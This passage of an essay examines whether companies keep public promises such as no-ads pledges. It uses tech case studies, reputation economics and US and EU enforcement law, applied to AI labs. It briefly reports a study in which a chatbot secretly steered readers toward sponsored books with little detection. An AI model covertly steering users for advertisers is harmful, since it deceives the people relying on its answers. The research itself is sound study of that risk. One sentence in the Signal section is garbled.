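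Google's promise about DoubleClick was more exact. DoubleClick placed ads on other companies' websites and used cookies, small files stored in the browser, to record which of those sites a person visited. Google agreed to buy it in 2007 for $3.1 billion. Critics feared that Google would link this browsing history to the names in its own accounts. The FTC cleared the purchase that December without imposing privacy conditions, which left the decision to Google's own policy. That policy came to include the sentence "We will not combine DoubleClick cookie information with personally identifiable information", with an exception for users who opted in.

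In June 2016 Google deleted the sentence. The new text said that, depending on a user's settings, activity on other sites and apps "may be associated with your personal information". Julia Angwin of ProPublica drew wide attention to the change that October in *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. Google asked existing account holders to agree to the new arrangement and turned it on by default for new accounts.

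Google kept the two sets of records apart by default for most of a decade, so the promise was worth something. Google then ended it by formal amendment. Each user could refuse the change for their own account, but no one could refuse it for users in general. Users who joined later had never been party to the old promise, and most would not have known about it.

### Netflix

When WhatsApp stopped charging in 2016, Fortune contrasted it with Netflix and HBO, whose customers paid well for programmes without ads. In its July 2019 letter to shareholders, Netflix called being free of advertising a deep part of its brand and said of any speculation to the contrary, "be confident that this is false". In March 2022, its finance chief said only that ads were not in the plan "now".

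The letter also explained that Netflix expected to be worth more in the long run if it competed for viewers' satisfaction rather than for ad revenue. This made the statement more believable while the forecast held, since staying ad-free was in the company's own interest, but it also meant Netflix would have no reason to stay ad-free if the forecast turned out wrong. Netflix lost 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter of 2022 and said it expected to lose two million more in the second. Its shares fell by about a third in a day. That November, a little over three years after the letter, it launched a plan with ads in the United States for $6.99 a month.

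Netflix had given the assurance only to shareholders, and after that fall few of them had reason to object. Subscribers could cancel, but most had no immediate complaint because the new plan was optional and the existing ones stayed ad-free. In 2023, however, Netflix stopped offering new American customers its cheapest ad-free plan, at $9.99 a month, so they had to pay $15.49 to avoid ads. OpenAI's promise of an ad-free paid plan for ChatGPT doesn't cover the price either.

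### DeepMind

DeepMind's promises concerned control more than advertising. When Google bought the lab in January 2014, press reports said that its founders had made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. Neither company ever published the names of the board's members or any decision it took.

A second set of promises came out of DeepMind's work in British hospitals. Its app Streams alerted doctors to signs of acute kidney injury, and DeepMind received records on about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospital trust in London to build and run it. *New Scientist* revealed the extent of the data sharing in 2016. DeepMind responded that it would never allow patient data to be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". It also appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who could question its staff and published their findings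 each year. Most companies offer much less, and such a panel is about the only way outsiders could learn whether a promise like this was being kept.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new division, Google Health. The reviewers would stop work because DeepMind did not think a panel made for a British unit suited a global one. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, said the move broke DeepMind's promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that nothing would move without their consent. The transfer took until September 2019, while the hospitals considered new contracts.

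Which side was right depends on what the promise meant. If it meant that Google would not link patients' kidney results to their Gmail accounts, there is no public evidence that Google broke it. If it meant, as patients would have understood it, that their records would stay out of Google's products, it seems to have lasted about two years, until Streams became a Google product. The hospitals were the only outsiders with a contract, and they could withhold their own data. The reviewers could criticise in public, but DeepMind had created their panel and could abolish it.

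DeepMind's leaders meanwhile tried to get a stronger guarantee. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it had already sold itself and depended on its owner for money. In 2019, Google's parent company had waived about £1.1 billion of its debts. A seller has more leverage before the sale, and the founders of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's used theirs to write an independent board into the sale agreement.

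### Wikipedia and Signal

Wikipedia ruled out ads after a revolt by contributors. A small web company called Bomis, run by Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, paid for the site in its first years. In February 2002 the other co-founder, Larry Sanger, mentioned that ads might one day help pay for the work. Much of the Spanish-language community left in protest, copied the articles to a server at the University of Seville and carried on there as *Enciclopedia Libre*. Wales then said that Wikipedia would carry no ads, and later that year the site moved from a .com address to .org. In 2003 he handed it to a new nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation.

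The volunteers could do this because they had written the articles under a licence that lets anyone copy them. The articles can still be copied, so if the foundation introduced ads, a group of editors could set up a rival site with the same encyclopedia, and the foundation could not legally stop them. WhatsApp's users could leave too, but they could not take the network of contacts with them.

The foundation now raises around $180 million a year, mostly in small donations, and volunteers write and edit the articles. Wales wrote in a 2011 fundraising appeal, "Advertising is not evil. But it doesn't belong here." Since 2021 the foundation has also sold high-volume access to its data to companies such as Google, so it does take commercial money, though not for showing anything to readers.

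Signal is closer to WhatsApp, since it offers the same service and has the same man behind it. After leaving Facebook, Acton gave $50 million to start the nonprofit Signal Foundation, as the Wall Street Journal extracts in pbokelly record. Signal's website says that the app has no ads and no affiliate marketers, and that no major technology company can ever acquire it. The last of these addresses what happened to WhatsApp. A nonprofit has no shares, so a buyer cannot win over its owners with an offer of $19 billion. (A nonprofit's directors can still restructure it or sell what it owns, within limits that charity law sets.)

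Refusing ads is expensive even at Signal's size. In a 2023 post, *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and Joshua Lund expected costs to reach about $50 million a year by 2025. The text messages that verify new users' phone numbers cost about $6 million a year. Privacy International's *What the app?* says that private messaging is expensive to run and that people are not used to paying for it. Signal depends on donors continuing to cover these costs. Its promise in its present form dates only from 2018, so it has not yet lasted as long as WhatsApp's did under Facebook.

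### What differed

| | Owner when the test came | Source of money | Who could stop a change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, no ads | Facebook (Meta) | A $1 fee until 2016, then its owner | Nobody outside Facebook | 11 years after the sale |
| Google, DoubleClick records kept apart | Public shareholders, with founders in control | Ads | Each user, for one account | About 8 years |
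| Netflix, no ads | Public shareholders | Subscriptions | Nobody | 3 years after the 2019 letter |
| DeepMind, patient data kept from Google | Google | Its owner | Each hospital, for its own data | About 2 years |
| Wikipedia, no ads | Bomis, a web company (a nonprofit since 2003) | Bomis, then donations | Volunteers, by copying the site | 24 years so far |
| Signal, no ads | A nonprofit | Donations | Its board | 8 years so far |

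The cost of running a service explains less than one might expect about why companies drop these promises. WhatsApp was extremely cheap to run, with 32 engineers for 450 million users when it was sold, and a dollar a year might well have kept it going indefinitely. But the fee could not repay Facebook, which needed ads to recover the purchase price and deliver the growth its shareholders expected. A change of owner doesn't explain everything either, since Netflix dropped its policy faster than WhatsApp did without ever changing owners.

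Where promises were broken, the person or company with the power to make the change also stood to gain a great deal from it. Wikimedia's trustees would have more money to spend if they sold ads, but they could not pay it out to themselves or to investors. Selling ads would also anger the donors who provide most of Wikimedia's income and the volunteers who do most of the work. Netflix depended on its customers too, but they wanted lower prices at least as much as they wanted the promise kept, and its shareholders wanted growth.

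People who objected to a change at WhatsApp or DeepMind could resign, complain or publish a critical report, but none of them could block it for everyone. The WhatsApp founders' clause came closest to a real obstacle, and Facebook overcame it by threatening a legal fight. Wikipedia's editors cannot formally veto ads either, but those who left in 2002 showed that ads could drive contributors away.

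AI labs can copy this only in part. Signal's budget is $50 million a year, while Anthropic has promised to pay at least $269 billion for computing over the coming years, which donations will not cover. A lab can adopt the nonprofit's protection against being sold, or give outsiders the power to object, but it will still have investors who expect a return.

### The trouble with learning from famous cases

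These six cases do not show how often companies break their promises, because the press is more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one, which produces no event to cover. Suppose a hundred companies promise never to sell ads and ten of them break the promise. If the press covers eight of those ten and only two of the ninety that kept it, 80% of the published cases will be broken promises, even though only 10% of the companies broke theirs.

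The kept promises are also a biased sample. Wikipedia and Signal are well known partly because they survived, while an ad-free nonprofit that ran out of money in its third year would not come to mind. So the table cannot establish that nonprofits keep promises better than companies do, although it gives some reasons why they might. Comparing them fairly would require a list of every such promise made in, say, 2012, including those by companies that later failed, and a record of what became of each.

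The date of the comparison also matters, because a promise that still stands may later be broken. In 2024, the same table would have counted WhatsApp's promise of an ad-free app among those that lasted, because the app still had no ads ten years after the sale.

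## Does the fear of losing trust keep a company to its word?

Facebook kept ads out of WhatsApp for eleven years after buying it, although users had no legal way to hold it to its promise. It may have feared that they would leave if it broke the promise. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this fear is strong enough to keep a seller honest.

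Their model assumes that no court enforces promises, managers want only money, and buyers cannot judge a product until they have paid for it. But buyers talk to each other, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them by the next period. This threat does not deter cheating in an ordinary competitive market, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm therefore earns nothing extra on future sales and gives up nothing by losing them. It makes more money by selling one batch of shoddy goods at the full price.

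A firm keeps its word only if customers pay more than the product costs to provide, year after year, so that it would lose more in future profit than it would gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money". So a company risks little by disappointing customers who bring it no profit. OpenAI put its ads on the free plan and the cheapest paid one, where it earned least per user.

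### The arithmetic of breaking a promise

Let *A* be the yearly profit from breaking a promise, *M* the yearly profit from existing customers and *s* the share of *M* that the company loses when some of them leave. Let *r* be the discount rate, which measures how much less the company values a dollar next year than a dollar today, and *P* any one-off penalty. A yearly sum that continues for ever is worth that sum divided by *r* today, so breaking the promise pays if

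(*A* − *sM*) / *r* > *P*

Suppose a hypothetical company makes $15 billion a year in profit from existing customers (*M*) and could make another $4 billion a year from ads (*A*) by breaking its promise, with a discount rate *r* of 10%. If breaking the promise drove away customers who account for 20% of existing profit, the company would lose $3 billion a year and come out $1 billion a year ahead. That gain is worth $10 billion today, so only a larger penalty would deter it. If the departing customers accounted for 30% of existing profit, the company would lose $4.5 billion a year, so it would keep its promise without any penalty. The break-even share is *A*/*M*, or about 27%.

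Reputation protects a promise about quality much better than a promise never to use a source of income. A company that cheats on quality in Klein and Leffler's model profits only once, because its buyers leave, while a company that starts selling ads profits every year. If the $4 billion came only once, the prospect of permanently losing just under 3% of existing profit would be enough to deter the company from selling ads.

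### Lock-in, debt and rivals

The company that would lose 30% of its profit keeps its promise by a narrow margin, and fairly small changes reverse the result.

| | Yearly gain | Yearly loss | Value of breaking today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, *s* = 30% | $4bn | $4.5bn | −$5bn |
| Lock-in halves *s* to 15% | $4bn | $2.25bn | $17.5bn |
| Rivals sell ads too, and *s* falls to 10% | $4bn | $1.5bn | $25bn |
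| Cheaper rivals cut *M* to $10bn | $4bn | $3bn | $10bn |

Lock-in grows as people build habits and store years of conversations in one assistant, but the evidence on how far this has gone is mixed. An analyst quoted in Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* thought most Americans used AI so casually that they could move to Gemini or Claude "and not miss a beat". However, EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* puts ChatGPT's churn, the rate at which users drop an app, at 25%, the lowest of any chatbot it compared, while Claude's was 36%. By September, many consumers had settled into routines with a preferred chatbot, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026).

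When rivals sell ads too, unhappy customers have nowhere better to go. Digiday made this point about Gemini, suggesting that people who switch to it to avoid ChatGPT's ads might only be postponing them. Rivals can also use ad income to lower prices and draw customers away from a company that keeps its promise, which leaves that company with less business to lose by breaking it. But if only one large assistant stays free of ads, people who hate ads may gather there, and they would be the first to leave if it introduced them.

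A company that urgently needs cash cares more about this year than about later ones, so its *r* rises. In the formula as it stands, a higher *r* shrinks both the gains and the losses from breaking a promise, and makes an immediate penalty more effective. The $10 billion benefit in the first example falls to $4 billion at an *r* of 25%. But a higher *r* can make breaking the promise worthwhile when ad income arrives quickly and customers leave slowly. Suppose again that *s* is 30%, but that the losses start a year after the gains. Breaking the promise then leaves the company about $0.9 billion worse off at an *r* of 10%, but $1.6 billion better off at 25%.

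In the extreme case Klein and Leffler describe, everyone knows the date on which a firm will close. No extra payment can keep the firm honest in its last period, because it has no later sales to lose. Customers then have no reason to trust it in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Trust can survive if the end is uncertain. A company that will go bankrupt without ad revenue is close to the position of a firm in its last period, since it has no future profit to protect unless it breaks the promise.

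Expected growth, by contrast, gives a company more reason to keep its promise. Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose later. If profit from existing business grew by 5% a year and ad profit stayed flat, the company that loses only 20% would also keep its promise. But advertising can grow quickly too, as OpenAI's first $1 billion showed.

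### Whether customers notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When the search page listed those books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one, about the share expected by chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to push them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of these readers reported any bias. Another version of the chatbot, told to hide its intentions, persuaded fewer people, 40.7%, but only 14.6% noticed anything.

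Disclosure did not help much. In another group, the researchers warned readers and labelled the sponsored books, and 55.5% still chose one. All the readers could exchange their book for a dollar. After they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The experiment is relevant to what would happen if OpenAI dropped its promise of independent answers, but the stakes were tiny and the readers had no long history with this chatbot. People might react more strongly to learning that their usual assistant had steered them.

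Suppose 22% of customers notice a breach and take 30% of their business elsewhere. The illustrative company then loses less than 7% of its business (*s*), and breaking the promise is worth about $30 billion. The 7% figure understates the loss if word spreads. One researcher who proved that answers favoured advertisers could inform millions of people who had noticed nothing, much as buyers tell each other in Klein and Leffler's model. So the credibility of a promise about hidden behaviour depends on whether competent outsiders are looking for breaches and can get the data.

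Time also weakens the penalty. Klein and Leffler add in a note that a firm gains more from cheating if new buyers arrive who don't know its past, or if old buyers forget it. Most of WhatsApp's users in 2025 had probably never read Koum's 2012 post.

The fear of losing trust also depends on customers agreeing that the company broke its word. Six Apart and Meta could each point to a narrow reading of its old promise. Such an argument can work without convincing everyone, as long as it divides the people who might otherwise have left together.

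### What users did when ads arrived

In a poll taken beforehand, on 27 and 28 January 2026, 63% of 1,085 US adults told Ipsos that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* (2026). Fewer people expected to leave or pay to avoid ads. Forrester polled 409 users in early February and found that 83% would keep using free services that carried ads, while 6% would move to a paid plan. In Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, 60% of free users said they would stay, 17% would pay to avoid ads and 17% would switch to an assistant without them. Forrester used its own online panel and did not weight the answers, and both Forrester and Zappi asked only about intentions.

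If people did what they told Zappi they would, OpenAI would have little to fear. Some free users would leave, but they pay nothing, and others would upgrade and bring in new money, so profit from existing customers might even rise. Paying users are a greater risk because a fifth of them told Zappi they would consider switching, but most of OpenAI's paid plans still have no ads.

In late March, about six weeks after the first ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. It published neither the metrics nor the numbers. A company that wants to expand advertising has a reason to choose measures that hold steady. Even measures chosen in good faith could miss a loss of trust, since someone who trusts the answers less may go on using ChatGPT just as often.

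Outside data show no mass departure from ChatGPT since ads began. Its app passed one billion monthly users in May, according to figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower cited in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). But ChatGPT's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Rivals were already gaining before ads began. In December 2025, traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 6% and traffic to Gemini's rose by 28%, Fortune (2026) reported.

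Another event in those months better shows how many people leave in anger. At the end of February, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits that Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes as similar. Users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Claude. Some accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune (2026).

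The protest looked enormous by some measures and small by others. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the app rose 295% in a day and one-star reviews rose 775%. The number of Americans using it that Saturday fell 13% from the day before, but was only 2% below the previous week's. Uninstalls peaked in the second week of March at about three times their usual level, but Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March.

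A 2% loss is far below the 27% that would deter the illustrative company. ChatGPT's American share fell between January and April by about 16% of its January level, which is also below 27%, even if anger over ads and the Pentagon deal caused the whole fall. But these figures measure users, and people who leave on principle may be more likely than average to pay for a subscription.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign

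Anthropic published its no-ads pledge alongside comic commercials for the Super Bowl, with titles such as "Betrayal" and "Violation". They ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." If users value such a promise, the campaign should have won Claude some customers.

Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, uses estimates from the app-data firm Appfigures. Claude's app had about 63,000 downloads a day in mid-January, more than 170,000 on the day of the Super Bowl, 8 February, and 225,000 at its peak nine days later. Net revenue through the app doubled, from about $270,000 to $545,000 a day. Claude's downloads were 211% higher in the week of the game than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were 2% lower.

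Any ad shown to 125 million people would bring in some customers, whatever its message, so it is more informative to compare Claude with its competitors, since OpenAI, Google and Meta also advertised during the game. Claude's daily users rose by 11% afterwards and ChatGPT's by 2.7%, according to BNP Paribas data in EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%*. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* gives Gemini's rise as 1.4%. But Claude started from a much smaller base, which makes a large percentage rise easier to reach. Apptopia (2026) credits most of Claude's success that winter to a better product and paid campaigns for app installations, and reports that its churn had fallen by 20 percentage points in seven months.

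The extra revenue was modest in any case. An extra $275,000 a day is about $100 million a year, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The app figures leave out subscriptions bought on the web, so the true gain was larger, but it would have to be many times larger to matter much to a company of that size. But the consumer business is becoming more valuable. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts Claude's mobile revenue per American user at $2.76 in May, up from less than 50 cents the previous September. If that continues, Anthropic will have more to lose by offending these customers than it had in February.

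### Staff, business customers and rivals

AI companies depend on researchers whom competitors would hire at once, so employees can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave in a way that ordinary users cannot. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Employee pressure won that pledge but did not stop Google from removing it in February 2025.

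Employees also have interests of their own. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft after the nonprofit's board dismissed him, and he returned within days. The staff had used their power to override the body responsible for the company's mission. Many employees own shares and would profit if advertising raised the company's value. Even the resignations of WhatsApp's founders did not keep ads out of the app.

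Business customers bring in much more money than free users, but a broken promise about ads would hardly affect them. A bank that uses Claude to read contracts loses nothing if a student's chatbot starts showing sponsored links. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm with many products has more at stake in each of them if customers let down by one product buy less of the others. That condition is doubtful for an AI company, because its business customers and free users are mostly different people.

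Large customers may even punish a company for keeping its word. The Pentagon ended Anthropic's contract because the company held to limits it had set. Anthropic gained new users as a result, but Axios judged the long-term effect on its business unclear.

Rivals have the strongest reason to watch whether a company keeps its word. Anthropic's films told a huge audience about OpenAI's plans for ads in ChatGPT before most people had seen one, which helped inform customers who might otherwise have missed the change. But rivals publicise what benefits them. The campaign mocked ads inside a chatbot's responses, whereas OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from the responses. A company that sells ads also gains nothing by complaining about another's, so rivals will police such promises only while at least one of them still refuses ads.

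### Whether a loud promise costs more to drop

Klein and Leffler explain why firms spend heavily on celebrity endorsements and elaborate commercials that contain little information. A firm can't recover that money, so the spending would make sense only if it expected years of profit from customers who trust it. Viewers can take the expense as a sign that the firm expects those profits. But the money already spent on Anthropic's films would give its managers no reason to keep the pledge later.

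A campaign that advertises a promise restrains a company by attracting customers who would leave if the company broke it. Suppose the company in the first example, which gains $10 billion by breaking its promise, wins new customers worth $1.5 billion a year in profit by advertising that it has no ads. If 80% of them would leave when ads arrived, the yearly loss rises from $3 billion to $4.2 billion, and breaking the promise is no longer profitable. Anthropic's estimated $100 million a year in extra app revenue is well below the $1.5 billion in yearly profit assumed here.

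Publicity also makes a promise harder to reinterpret. Anthropic's written pledge allows for a change of policy, but the line in the films does not, and many more people heard it. If ads came to Claude, OpenAI could replay the films. Most of Netflix's viewers, by contrast, had no slogan to quote against it.

This protection will weaken unless Anthropic keeps repeating its pledge, because a smaller share of its customers will know about it each year. Huang reports that Claude's audience in May was more than five times its size a year earlier, and many of the newer users probably came for its abilities or because of the Pentagon dispute. Klein and Leffler observe that firms advertise their past advertising, with lines such as "as seen on 'The Tonight Show'", because its effect depends on how much of it customers remember. Anthropic could do the same by repeating its pledge each year.

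## Can regulators and courts enforce a public promise?

Anthropic's promise became subject to advertising law when the company aired it in Super Bowl ads. American law doesn't require companies to keep every public promise, but breaking one is unlawful if the promise misled people, if the company dropped it unfairly, or if it was part of a contract, a regulator's order or a document for investors.

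### How American consumer law treats a broken promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test as restated by the FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters enough to affect what they do. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead. Its 1983 policy statement on deception gives failure to perform promised services as an example. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

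The FTC first used these rules against a changed privacy policy in 2004. Gateway Learning sold Hooked on Phonics, a reading course for children. Its website promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to share information about children under 13. According to the FTC, Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers in April 2003, along with their children's age ranges and genders. On 20 June it rewrote the policy to say that it might "from time to time" pass such details to "reputable companies". The new text, which the FTC (2004) reproduced in its complaint, told people who objected to write, phone or email. Gateway did not tell existing customers that anything had changed.

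The FTC charged that Gateway's original promises were false because it rented out customers' data while those promises were still in force, and that it deceived customers by not giving them the notice of changes it had promised. It also charged Gateway with unfairness for applying its new policy to information collected under the old one. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that customers received unwanted mail and sales calls, could not reasonably avoid them, and got no benefit that made up for the harm. Amending the policy therefore did not protect Gateway from an unfairness charge over the old data.

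Gateway settled without admitting a violation. The order required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before sharing anything it had collected before 20 June 2003, but it could share what it collected later under the new policy. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Many companies reserve the right to change their policies, but Gotshall (2004) warned in *Website Privacy Policies* that such a clause does not entitle them to apply a change to data they already hold.

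Jessica Rich, one of Beales's successors, applied the same rule when Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014. She told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep honouring its privacy promises after the sale, and that they needed users' affirmative consent before making material changes to how they used data already collected. For data collected later, the FTC reports, she only recommended letting users opt out. FTC staff told other businesses that a change of owner does not end a company's privacy promises. But the letter concerned data, so it did not prevent ads in the app.

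EPIC cited Rich's letter in its 2016 complaint about WhatsApp's sharing of phone numbers with Facebook. The case was harder than Gateway's because WhatsApp had asked users to agree. Three years later the FTC brought a large privacy case against Facebook, but none of the charges it announced concerned the WhatsApp data sharing.

In 2024 FTC staff gave AI companies a similar warning. They wrote that a company might break the law if it started sharing people's data or training AI on it and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They added that users attracted by a promise may find it hard to switch services after the company drops it. The warning covers quiet changes to how a company treats data it already has. A company can usually drop a promise lawfully if it gives clear notice and applies the change only going forward.

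### A first breach costs little

Gateway gave up $4,608, its profit from renting the data. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It obtains an order, usually by settlement, and can seek civil penalties if the company then violates the order.

In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the resulting order barred it from misrepresenting how far it shared people's information. According to the FTC (2019), four months after the order became final in August 2012, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could see their information, but the sharing continued. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps, but it kept sharing such data with some developers until at least June 2018. The FTC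 also charged Facebook with deceiving people by asking for phone numbers to secure their accounts without telling them that it also used the numbers for ads.

In its 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, and accepted a 20-year order. The order requires an independent committee of directors to oversee privacy, Mark Zuckerberg to personally certify compliance every quarter, and an outside assessor, whom the FTC can remove, to check the company's work. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, including Rohit Chopra, who objected that it did not change the business model that had led to the violations.

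Even this penalty would not have deterred the hypothetical company that gained $10 billion by breaking its promise. Penalties also come late. At a discount rate of 10%, $5 billion paid in July 2019 was worth only about $2.7 billion in December 2012, when the violations began. Like Gateway, an AI lab that has never settled with the FTC would probably face little beyond an order for its first breach.

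State attorneys general can seek penalties without an earlier order against the company. California's can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, a company that misled a million customers could face $2.5 billion in penalties. Courts have discretion over the count and the amount, so the actual penalty would probably be far smaller. Attorneys general also supervise charities, and two of them used that authority to obtain agreements from OpenAI about its nonprofit.

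### Why a merger remedy binds harder

In 2014, the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp for its effect on competition. Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users with their Facebook accounts automatically. After WhatsApp began sharing phone numbers with Facebook in 2016, the Commission concluded that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017.

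The Commission fined Facebook for two misleading answers about what it could do in 2014. Koum's promises to users played no part in the fine. The Commission also left its approval of the merger in place, because it had judged that the deal would not harm competition even if Facebook could match the accounts. The fine was less than 0.5% of Facebook's 2016 revenue of over $27 billion.

In November 2019, when Google announced that it would buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit for $2.1 billion, it promised not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for its ads. Google could have rewritten this pledge, as it rewrote its promise about DoubleClick, but the European Commission approved the purchase in December 2020 only after Google had turned the pledge into formal commitments. The Commission had worried that the data would make Google's already strong advertising business harder to compete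 with.

Under these commitments, Google may not use health and wellness data from the Fitbit devices of users in the European Economic Area for its ads, and it must store that data separately from its advertising data. The restriction lasts ten years, and the Commission can extend it by up to ten more if it can justify doing so. A monitoring trustee, whom Google pays but the Commission approves, can inspect Google's records, interview its staff and report on whether Google is complying.

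The same promise became much stronger because the Commission controlled changes to it and could punish a breach. Google can ask to change the commitments, but the Commission decides. If Google broke them, the Commission could reopen its approval of the deal and fine the company up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company in 2020 would have been over $18 billion. Google accepted these terms because it wanted the approval. A company that publishes a pledge on its blog gets no approval in return, so nobody is in a position to demand terms.

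Merger remedies still have weaknesses. Google's covers only users in Europe, and it will lapse in the early 2030s unless the Commission extends it. Australia's competition regulator refused a similar undertaking from Google in December 2020, partly because it doubted it could monitor compliance effectively. Regulators can also obtain these remedies only when companies merge, and they use them to protect competition. If a larger company tried to buy Anthropic, a regulator could demand that Claude stay free of ads only if it thought ads would weaken competition.

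### What users can claim for themselves

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, so users who want to sue must rely on contract law or state consumer laws. A contract claim is hard to win because the terms of service usually leave out pledges made on blogs and state that they are the whole agreement. The company can also change the terms, and a user who keeps using the service after notice of a change has usually accepted it.

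Notice of a change has to reach the user. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a phone company had taken over a customer's long-distance service and posted new terms on its website, including extra charges and a ban on class actions. He used the service for four years without knowing about them. A federal appeals court held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. The ruling protects users from hidden changes but does little to stop a company that emails everyone its new terms.

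In early 2024 Amazon put ads into Prime Video and charged subscribers an extra $2.99 a month to remove them. American subscribers brought a class action, which a federal judge in Seattle dismissed in 2025 because Amazon's terms allowed it to change Prime's benefits. A German consumer association sued over the same change in Germany. In December 2025 a Munich court ruled, in a decision open to appeal, that Amazon could not unilaterally add ads to existing contracts and that its email to customers had misled them about this.

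European law generally gives consumers more protection. A 2019 directive on digital services lets a provider change a continuing service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. Customers can leave without paying a fee if the change does them more than minor harm. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data, but the right to leave without a fee adds little for users who pay nothing.

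American users also have trouble showing a loss. California's unfair competition law lets people sue only if they have lost money or property, and a free user who sees an ad has lost neither. A subscriber might argue that she paid extra because the service had no ads, but the most she could expect to recover is part of her fee. Many consumer contracts also require individual arbitration, and few people will go through that for a $30 claim.

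### What a prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left one out. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable.

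These rules test whether a statement was true when the registration took effect. "Claude has no ads" is a checkable fact, but "Claude will remain ad-free" is a statement of intention, so a court would probably ask whether the company sincerely held that intention at the time. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), holding that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it later proves wrong, though a company can be liable for omitting facts that undercut it. Anthropic would be at serious risk of liability if it told investors that Claude would stay ad-free while its managers already had a plan to launch ads, but probably not if they sincerely meant it and changed their minds two years later.

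Under Section 11, investors must also sue within three years of the offering, and they can recover only if the shares have lost value. Ads would more likely raise Anthropic's share price, in which case the investors entitled to sue would have made money from the broken promise.

Lawyers who draft a prospectus try to limit liability by listing what might go wrong. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A similar warning that the company might introduce advertising would protect it from shareholder lawsuits and weaken the pledge for users.

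### California's SB 53

One American law requires AI companies to keep promises they have written themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer that trains the largest models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The developer may rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law sets no waiting period before the new version applies.

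SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company's failure to follow its framework.

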